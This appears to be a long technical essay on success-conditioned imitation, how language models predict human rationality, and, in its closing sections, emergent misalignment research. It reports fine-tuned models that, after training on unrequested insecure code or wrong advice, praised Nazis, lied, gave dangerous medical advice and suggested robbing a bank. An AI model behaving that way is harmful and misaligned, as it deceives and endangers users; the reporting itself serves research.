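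This can correct a shared error. Suppose that in the second chess example the best move wins 60% of the time, the tempting blunder 20% and the other moves 50%. In the games they won, players chose the best move 0.24/0.405 = 59% of the time and the blunder only 22%. A vote among the winners therefore picks the best move instead of the blunder that a vote among all players would pick.

The improvement is often modest, though. Sampling from the winners' moves raises the win rate in this example from 40.5% to 49.3%, while always playing the best move gives 60%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that imitating the actions that led to success never lowers the success rate, provided that the model learns them exactly and that success is the real goal. For a single decision, the relative gain equals

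(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²,

with each action weighted by how often the demonstrators took it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the demonstrators choose between them evenly, imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

Russo also showed that this gain equals a particular measure of how much the policy has changed. A developer can therefore compare the model's action probabilities before and after training on the successes, without running new trials. If the probabilities have barely changed, the developer can expect little improvement.

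### When luck looks like skill

A high score can also come from luck. In an example from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, an agent chooses between a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so heavily otherwise that its average is −2.5. The demonstrators choose all three actions equally often. Among the episodes that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble, so a model asked for a reward of 1 will copy those proportions. Its average reward is

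(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17.

More data cannot fix this, because the model already predicts correctly what people did when they ended up with 1, whereas the user wants to know what to do to get 1. Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the environment's random events.

Their remedy is to condition on an average. The method first sorts the recorded episodes into groups that reflect what the agent did, and penalises any grouping that helps to predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gambling example, each action could form its own group, so the losing gamble would be labelled −2.5 even in episodes where it paid off.

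| Task (best possible expected score: 1) | Conditioned on the actual return | Conditioned on the group's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Chess ratings have a similar advantage over the results of single games. A weak player can win a game because the opponent blundered, but a rating averages over many games, which cancels out much of the luck. The rating is therefore the safer label when both are available.

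Setting the reward threshold too high also encourages risky choices. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but usually give close to 0 or close to 1. The last reliably gives about 0.9. Imitating only the choices whose reward exceeded a fairly high threshold favours the reliable option and works better than weighting choices by their rewards. If the threshold is too high, most of the imitated choices come from the volatile options, and the learned policy is worse than choosing at random.

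A label is also useless if it never varies. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess model that follows written descriptions of playing style. Every player described in its training data had a rating of at least 2200, and asking the model for weak or strong play had no effect on its strength. Asking for a rating higher than any in the data may also fail, since nothing in training shows how play should change. Even when labels vary, asking for a higher level may only bring out skill the model already has. Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer of Maia-2 to improve its play at low ratings, using as targets moves it already chose at its highest rating.

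### Score and quality labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot systems have moved from labelling whole episodes to labelling individual actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in π*0.6, trained a separate network to estimate how close a robot was to finishing its task. They used its estimates to calculate each action's advantage, which measures how much better things went after the action than expected from that situation. They then trained the robot's policy on both good and bad actions, each labelled by whether its advantage was high enough. When the robot was in use, they gave the policy the label for good actions to get the better behaviour.

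On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also used new practice by the robots and corrections from human experts, so the labels alone don't account for these gains. Advantage labels are fairer than final scores because they don't reward an action just because the situation was easy. However, a lucky event soon after an action can still make it look good.

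A model can also learn to ignore the label it is conditioned on. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found that a plain policy conditioned on advantage changed its actions too little when the requested advantage changed. Replacing the network with a transformer did not help much, but changing how the policy represents actions and trains on them did. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that a Decision Transformer does not need the whole history of past targets and performs worse when given it, so the paper's method uses only the current target.

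In language models, labels usually describe the text itself rather than its results. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. The best simple method was to train the model on text together with its score. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on its score, and began with the "good" marker when generating text. This method reduced undesirable text while keeping performance on other tasks close to that of ordinary pretraining.

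Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used similar labels to improve ability. Another language model rated documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and the researchers put one of five labels, from low to high, at the start of each one. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only selected mathematics and code documents. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2%.

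In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, labelled training matched ordinary training with as little as 36% of the computation, including the cost of rating the documents. Without a label in the prompt, the model did about as well as one trained normally. The benefit therefore came from using the label to ask for good text, much as the models in the grid experiment needed the expert label.

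The gains were smaller when the data were already high-quality. In fine-tuning on curated conversations, average scores rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the coding score fell by 0.9 points on one dataset. A larger model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens improved by 10.3 points on one coding test but fell by 4.7 on another. Longer written critiques worked better than the five labels in some tests, raising one average from 53.1 to 55.7. These results show that training with quality labels can work better than training without them, but they don't show that the models outperformed the best writers in their data.

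*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the good and bad labels with 844 features describing the text to come. The model receives these features through a separate channel that the ordinary text cannot alter.

### Choosing as if later moves will be poor

Even when luck plays no part, asking a model for success can lead it to choose a worse action than it could have. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). The model learns how good an action is from what happened when its demonstrators took it. If the demonstrators usually made mistakes after a good first action, the model rates that action as bad, even if it would have continued correctly itself.

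Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. If the demonstrators choose at random, half of them start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those go on to choose two more. Wins that start with a diamond therefore make up 1/8 of all games, and wins that start with a heart make up 1/4. A model trained on these games and asked to win starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time.

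This is the wrong preference, because after a first diamond the model would always choose two more and win. Its overall win rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%, above the demonstrators' 37.5% but well short of 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the win rate worse, because the model's most likely first choice is a heart, and always choosing it wins only half the time. Using a larger model or training on more games of the same kind would give the same result.

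The remedy is to retrain the model on its own successful games, which show what happens when the model makes the later moves. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond.

| Rounds of retraining | Starts with a diamond | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite task with a fixed length and a win-or-lose reward at the end, as long as the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation. Progress can be very slow. In Russo's example, where two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the model would need about 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing the better action 99% of the time. With limited data, a rare but good action might also disappear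 from the successful games before the model learns to prefer it.

The researchers tested the remedy on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on games it had played. With a draw counted as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When moving second, it rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there. Retraining improved play, but the measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, so the experiment does not show that play improved because incoherence was removed. The theory guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the long run.

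If the data contain some skilled demonstrators, accurately labelling who is acting can avoid the problem without retraining. Suppose 1% of the card players are experts who always choose three diamonds. A model asked for a win would still start with a diamond only 35% of the time, because most wins come from players who choose at random, but a model asked for an expert's move would always choose a diamond. Retraining doesn't require experts, but it does require a place to practise and a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

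Practice also helps with the problem Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guesses as if an informed expert had made them. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on games played by experts who knew a padlock's full code, part of which changed from game to game. The model greatly overestimated its chance of success after its own guesses, and retraining it on its own attempts reduced the measured error from 1.39 to 0.18. Training language models on human ratings of their answers also exposes them to the results of their own output. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this exposure may be one reason such training makes the models more capable, but they tested only small models on simple games.

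## Checking how capable and rational a language model takes people to be

Chess researchers can compare a model's estimate of players' skill with their ratings. Text rarely comes with ratings, so a language model learns about human ability from the text itself. Researchers test what it learned by comparing its predictions of what people will do with records of what they did.

### Predicting text by inferring its writer

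Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that predicting text well requires some model of whoever wrote it. As the mixture formula implies, a language model predicts better when it works out who is probably writing. Andreas claimed that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, goals and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models generate.

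Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both, including any contradictions. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and sampled new ones from it. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

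This is about the best accuracy possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets has a 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 chance of taking the first five statements from the same set, which makes them indistinguishable from an A or B author at that point. Since these authors write a third of the articles, even a perfect observer would be wrong 1/48 of the time, or about 2%.

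Andreas could also make the network imitate one kind of author. When he started it from the average activations for A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

Larger models can make similar distinctions about what a person knows. Andreas gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was described as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then explained why this was wrong. But Andreas also showed samples that contradicted themselves within a few sentences, so the model did not always keep track of a consistent writer.

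### Why text is a skewed record of competence

Writers delete many of their mistakes and leave out what they don't find worth describing. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, suggest that learning from such edited text may make models inaccurate about how people behave. Text also often describes choices instead of recording them. A book about gambling is more likely to explain how to calculate the odds than to list thousands of bets people placed.

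Suppose people choose the better of two options 70% of the time, and good choices are three times as likely as bad ones to be published. Good choices then make up 2.1/2.4 = 87.5% of the choices in the published text. If the better option is worth 1 more than the other, the true value of β in the Boltzmann formula is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but a model that predicted the text perfectly would act as if β were 1.95.

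Text can also be skewed the other way, making people seem less capable and rational than they are, because psychologists and economists publish a great deal about people's mistakes. Only comparing a model's predictions with people's real behaviour can show which effect is stronger in that model.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues made this comparison with choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

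The standard of rational choice was expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5, so a person who maximises expected value would take it over a certain $4.

They gave the models three tasks:

- predict what one participant would choose;
- predict the share of participants who would choose each gamble;
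- simulate a participant by making the choice themselves.

Prediction and simulation can give different results. A model might always choose the gamble with the higher expected value when asked for its own choice, yet correctly predict that many people would not. In this study, however, the two tasks gave similar results. The table shows correlations for the prediction task, both when the models answered immediately and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

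| Model | With people's choices, immediate answer | With people's choices, after reasoning | With expected value, immediate answer | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

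After reasoning, every model predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did. When GPT-4o simulated a participant after reasoning, its choices correlated 0.90 with expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's own choices.

The reported errors imply that, after reasoning, GPT-4o predicted people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. The figures for people are consistent with most participants choosing that gamble in about 74% of problems. If so, GPT-4o could have correctly predicted at most about a ninth of the cases in which most people chose the other gamble.

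Reasoning still raised each model's correlation with people, because people follow expected value more often than not. A model can thus get better at predicting people while exaggerating how rational they are even more. Correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence. For three of the four models tested with and without reasoning, the mean squared error of the predictions was higher with reasoning, partly because the models then gave the same answer every time, while participants disagreed with one another.

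When the models answered without reasoning first, they were neither very rational nor very human-like. Of the 18 theories of choice the researchers fitted to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers, the best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes used the stated probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them completely. Adding demographic details about the participant made little difference, but asking GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys brought its predictions closer to what people had chosen.

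People can reasonably choose an option with a lower expected value. Someone who takes the certain $4, for example, may dislike risk. These results show that the models mispredicted people's choices, but not whether the models overestimated people's skill or misjudged their attitude to risk.

### Inferring what someone prefers

Liu and colleagues then tested what the models infer about a person from their choices. They used a 2017 experiment in which participants read 47 decisions by another person, who each time chose a group of items that included an item, X. Participants ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For example, giving up sweets A and B to get sweet X would be stronger evidence than giving up A alone, while choosing one electric shock over two would be weak evidence of liking that shock.

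The rational benchmark used the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, and Bayes' rule to calculate the average value of X implied by each decision. For sweets, people's ranking correlated with this benchmark at 0.98. GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated at 0.95 with the benchmark and 0.97 with people. For shocks, its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the benchmark and 0.87 with people. Correlations were lower for weaker models and for immediate answers. For sweets, Llama-3-8B reached a correlation of 0.66 with people after reasoning, and GPT-4o reached 0.65 without reasoning.

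People also expect others to be more rational than they are, which may explain why a model with the same fault seems human-like to its users. However, the ranking test is not very sensitive to how rational the observer thinks people are, because for any positive β, giving up A and B for X is stronger evidence of wanting X than giving up A alone. The close match shows that GPT-4o and people both treat choices as signs of what someone wants, but it doesn't show what value of β either would assign. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict choices between gambles, so we can't tell whether the models' predictions were worse than people's would have been.

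### Risky choices by later models

Most later studies asked models to make their own choices, so they are more relevant to simulation than to prediction. They confirm that models which reason before answering tend to follow expected value.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented in many different ways. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal expected-value maximiser, while the correlations for leading conversational models were below 0.5. But the conversational models didn't match people's choices closely either, since no leading model's correlation with people exceeded 0.42. People's own correlation with the maximiser was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked problems on which people depart from expected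 value.

When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, the leading models became more like people and less like the maximiser. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones.

A model that outperforms people may also make decisions differently, not just more reliably. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 360 people three standard psychological tests. In one, a player learns from experience which of four decks of cards pays best in the long run, and all five models beat the human participants. In another, players bet on which colour of box hides a coin. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't. But people raised their bets considerably as the odds improved, and the models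 adjusted theirs much less.

Other studies found that models make choices that look like human biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions from classic experiments. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, more advanced models were usually more rational, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. On questions about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the same irrational answer as most people on four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

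Claude 3 Opus was also one of the models whose predictions Liu and colleagues found too rational, so the age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. The type of question might explain it, because many books and articles describe the classic experiments and the answers most people gave, whereas few discuss any particular problem in choices13k. Six questions are also too few to establish a general tendency.

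Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested on an investment task. The preferences changed across prompts in ways inconsistent with a stable attitude to risk, so a result from one kind of question may not carry over to another.

Agents can also behave similarly on average while deciding in different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) asked people and two small commercial models to choose between the same two options 100 times. In one task, option A always paid 0, and option B paid 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10. Option B loses 0.1 on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time, as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time.

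The models' choices depended mostly on the previous round. They avoided option B right after a large loss and returned to it a round later. On average across four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option did better in the previous round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices but only 67% of people's. Someone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the models had learned a human bias.

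Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a comparable mismatch in shopping decisions. When the prompt described a purchase as a treat instead of a practical necessity, all 12 models chose the more expensive product more often, as people do. According to the theory of human choice they tested, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26% of model and prompt combinations showed both changes. Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the wording.

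### Copying biases from reports about people

A model can pick up a bias from a description of other people's behaviour, even if the description labels it a bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and a version of Qwen 2.5.

Researchers told the models about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which were worth exactly the same. In one experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices don't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, because the amounts of Tenits were larger. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as much as when the prompt described a genuine preference. In its explanations, GPT-4o said every time that people preferred that currency.

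Copying was less common when it lowered the expected payoff. In the experiment with a genuine preference, 37.5% of runs followed the preference when doing so did not lower the expected payoff, and 17% did when it halved the payoff.

Another experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers measure it with λ, which is 1 if the two have equal weight and 2 if losses count double. After a report that most people were loss-averse, Qwen's average λ was 1.74, compared with about 0.94 after a report of the opposite. Whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583 made almost no difference. In a further test, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no scientific paper in the prompt and 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a study that had estimated people's λ at 1.96.

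These experiments put the reports in the prompt, so they don't prove that reports in the training text have the same effect. In the test with the abstract, the instructions also told the models to use only the information provided, which made copying a reasonable response. But the results could explain why a model can follow expected value on an unfamiliar gamble and give the typical human answer to a famous one. So a biased answer doesn't prove that the model has learned how people reach their choices.

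### Separating the effects of pretraining, later training and the prompt

A language model could overestimate how rational people are because of its pretraining text, later training that rewards correct or approved answers, or the prompt. The best way to isolate the effect of later training is to compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the finished model built from it.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 such pairs. They call the finished models aligned, meaning developers had trained them further on instructions or human preferences. The researchers described each situation up to the point where a person had to decide, then recorded the probability the model gave each possible decision. They counted how often each kind of model's probabilities correlated better with what people did, leaving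 out pairs in which neither model did well or either rarely produced a valid answer.

| Human decisions | Pairs in which the base model did better | Pairs in which the aligned model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
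| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models were worse than base models at predicting people who had a history with their opponent and might retaliate or return a favour. They were better at predicting single decisions, where people stay closer to textbook answers. The advantage also shifted within bargaining games. The aligned model won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but the base model won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

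Shapira and colleagues suggest that later training shifts probability towards behaviour that human raters approve of. For example, a base model might predict a 30% chance that someone will reject an unfair offer. If later training multiplies the odds of acceptance by 5, the predicted chance of rejection falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 5), or about 8%, even though people are still just as likely to reject the offer.

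The lottery result is an important exception because lotteries most resemble the gambles in Liu and colleagues' study. Later training improved predictions of lottery choices, so it can't be the whole reason that models predict such choices badly. It may still make the predictions too rational, since predictions that follow expected value more closely can correlate better with people's choices.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also reports that base models predict human behaviour better than post-trained ones in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for models trained on instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap grew across generations of Qwen models. For risky choices, Ge and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing related open models. Those with extra training in mathematical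 reasoning behaved like expected-value maximisers, while their conversational counterparts did not.

Pretraining also affects a model's biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on both its own usual instruction data and the other's. They measured 32 biases in every model and repeated the training with three random seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

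Itzhak and colleagues' finding concerns which biases a model has relative to others, so later training could still make a model more rational overall. The groups also overlapped a good deal. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03.

Changing only the prompt can have a very large effect. Asking GPT-4o to reason raised the correlation between its predictions and expected value from 0.28 to 0.94. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning pushed models towards expected value. In its tests, a small Qwen3 model switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value.

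All three causes therefore have some support. None of these experiments varied how heavily the pretraining text was edited, so they do not test Liu and colleagues' suggestion that editing gives models a mistaken impression of people. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models on edited and unedited accounts of the same decisions.

### Training models on human choices

A more direct remedy is to train a model on people's actual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments.

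Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this with fourteen smaller models. Fine-tuning reduced the average loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.731 to 0.528 on new participants in familiar experiments, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 48% to 59%. With enough trainable parameters, a model of this size matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter original.

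Fine-tuning helped much less reliably in new experiments. On 18 of these, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Larger models generally did better on the new experiments, although size had made little difference on familiar ones.

Critics had suggested that such models merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier choices. To test this, Oh and Gobet replaced the details of the tasks and their outcomes with generic placeholders but kept the earlier choices. This removed 75.7% of the improvement from fine-tuning, so the models had been using the details. Predicting choices well still doesn't show that a model reaches them as people do. Oh and Gobet recommend using their models to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given kind of experiment, not as theories of human thought.

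Models built to predict decisions can also match people's choices more closely than much newer general-purpose models do. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares several of these "decision models" with language models, including Google's Gemini Argon, on seven economic games. The measure was how far a model's distribution of choices was from people's, as a percentage of the possible range. Three of the decision models were closer to people than each of nine language models, by between 9 and 20 percentage points. A model that stands in for a population needs to match the whole distribution, because one that always gives the average answer misrepresents nearly everyone.

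### Asking a model to be less capable

Teachers might want a simulated student to practise on, and software designers might want a simulated beginner, but telling a model to play such a role doesn't guarantee realistic mistakes. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that described the decision-maker as naive or as an expert. With either prompt, the base models still won about 95% of comparisons against models with later training, so the role did not make up for what that training had changed.

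Role prompts can also produce exaggerated behavior. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel mild fear, the models never gambled, however good the odds. Frightened people take fewer risks, but they still respond to the size of the prize. Adding a fear vector to the models' internal activations gave more gradual and human-like effects, though less reliably. By contrast, when Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors, their answers became only modestly more rational.

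A realistic novice makes specific mistakes but gets other things right. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a simulated student as a model that applies one misconception wherever it is relevant and reasons correctly elsewhere. A simulated tutor must have learned many misconceptions and still solve every problem correctly when asked.

A simulated student should also respond realistically to teaching. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a faithful simulation should correct its answer only when the feedback addresses the misconception behind it. For example, a student who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately will think that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. This student should correct the answer after an explanation of common denominators, but not after a general request to check it. A model that corrects itself whatever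 feedback it gets was probably solving the problem normally and acting out an error.

Training on mistakes seems to work better than relying on instructions alone. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated wrong answers paired with the misconceptions behind them, and kept the pairs in which each could be inferred from the other. Models trained on these pairs became better at simulating students' wrong answers and at identifying the misconception that led to a given answer.

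A model sometimes performs badly without anyone asking it to. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, an early model for writing programs. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when told to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models.

The mixture formula predicts this. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, and the other half are careless and put one in 40%. Before a model sees any code, its best prediction for the chance of a bug is 22.5%. After it sees one buggy function, the odds are 8 to 1 that the programmer is careless, and the predicted chance of a bug in the next function rises to 36%. A larger model is better at recognising subtle bugs, so it has stronger evidence that the programmer is careless.

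Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. A single potential bug in a partly written program cut the success rate of one model, CodeGen, by more than half. Part of this drop may simply show that flawed code is harder to finish. Placing the bug in a separate, finished function avoids that problem, because the new function is then no harder to write. Both studies used models that are now several generations old and had little or no later training for correctness, so developers should repeat the test on the model they plan to use. (Fine-tuning a model on flawed code is a different matter, because it changes the weights.)

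### How to check a model

The check should use the same prompts and settings as the intended application, because both can change the answer.

1. Decide what the model has to do. Predicting a person's choice, acting as that person, choosing well and inferring what someone wants are separate tasks, and each needs its own test.

2. Collect recent records of real choices by the relevant people. Avoid famous experiments, or change their wording and numbers. Include plenty of cases where most people do not choose the option that a rational rule recommends, and report the results for those cases separately.

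3. Compare probabilities, not just the most likely answers. If 70% of people choose an option worth 1 more than the alternative, their β is 0.85. If the model predicts 95%, its implied β is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so it greatly overestimates how reliably they choose. Allow for risk aversion when calculating what each option is worth, or a difference in taste will look like a lack of skill. An error in β also affects any values that the model later infers from people's behaviour.

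4. Repeat the test with and without written reasoning, and with a history of the person's earlier choices. If the base version is available, give it the same cases. These comparisons show whether to change the prompt, switch to the base model or train on human choices.

5. To test a simulated novice, include problems that the misconception shouldn't affect and feedback that shouldn't correct it.

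6. Place competent work before the task in some runs and flawed work in others, while keeping the task the same. A drop after flawed work means the model can do better than it is doing, and that its users should check what else is in the prompt.

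## Telling unskilled demonstrations from ill-intentioned ones

A function with a security hole may come from a well-meaning programmer who made a mistake or from a skilled one who wanted a way in. The code can be identical, just as the same two steps along a line fit both an agent whose goal is A and an agent with a negative β whose goal is B. Buggy code in a prompt affects a model only during that prompt, but after fine-tuning on such code, whatever the model has learned about the author can affect everything it does. In a chat model, the author of every training answer is the assistant, the character the model plays after training.

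### What a pattern of flaws implies

A single flaw is weak evidence about its author, but a series can be strong evidence. Suppose an observer thinks an assistant is 94% likely to be competent and honest, 5% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, these three types write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. When a user asks for insecure code, all three provide it. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs.

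| Evidence | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| One insecure answer | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Five insecure answers | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| Five insecure and five secure answers | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Five insecure answers that users asked for | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Constant failure suggests malice, because careless people get some things right. But a saboteur who introduced errors only 30% of the time would look the same as a careless author who made errors at that rate, so the error rate can't always distinguish them. We would need experiments to learn whether a fine-tuned model responds to flaws like an observer who reasons this way.

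### Insecure code and the teaching control

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts contained cues from coding. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow flaw to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

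They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The teaching control shows that insecure code alone does not cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the code had no such effect in the control because the assistant's behaviour no longer implied bad intentions. However, the control's requests also made the insecure answers much easier to predict, and a model has less to learn from answers it already predicts, whatever it represents about the author's motives. The control can't separate these two explanations.

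The control also turned out to produce some misalignment when Dubiński and colleagues retested it with questions worded like the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. The rate for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

### Wrong advice, obvious and subtle

The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area, they had a model write correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. Every dataset of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly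 rob a bank.

Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. This may be partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Models trained on them gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

A model told to write wrong answers might leave traces of that instruction in its wording, and a model fine-tuned on those answers might copy the traces. To check this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

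### Features linked to a harmful persona

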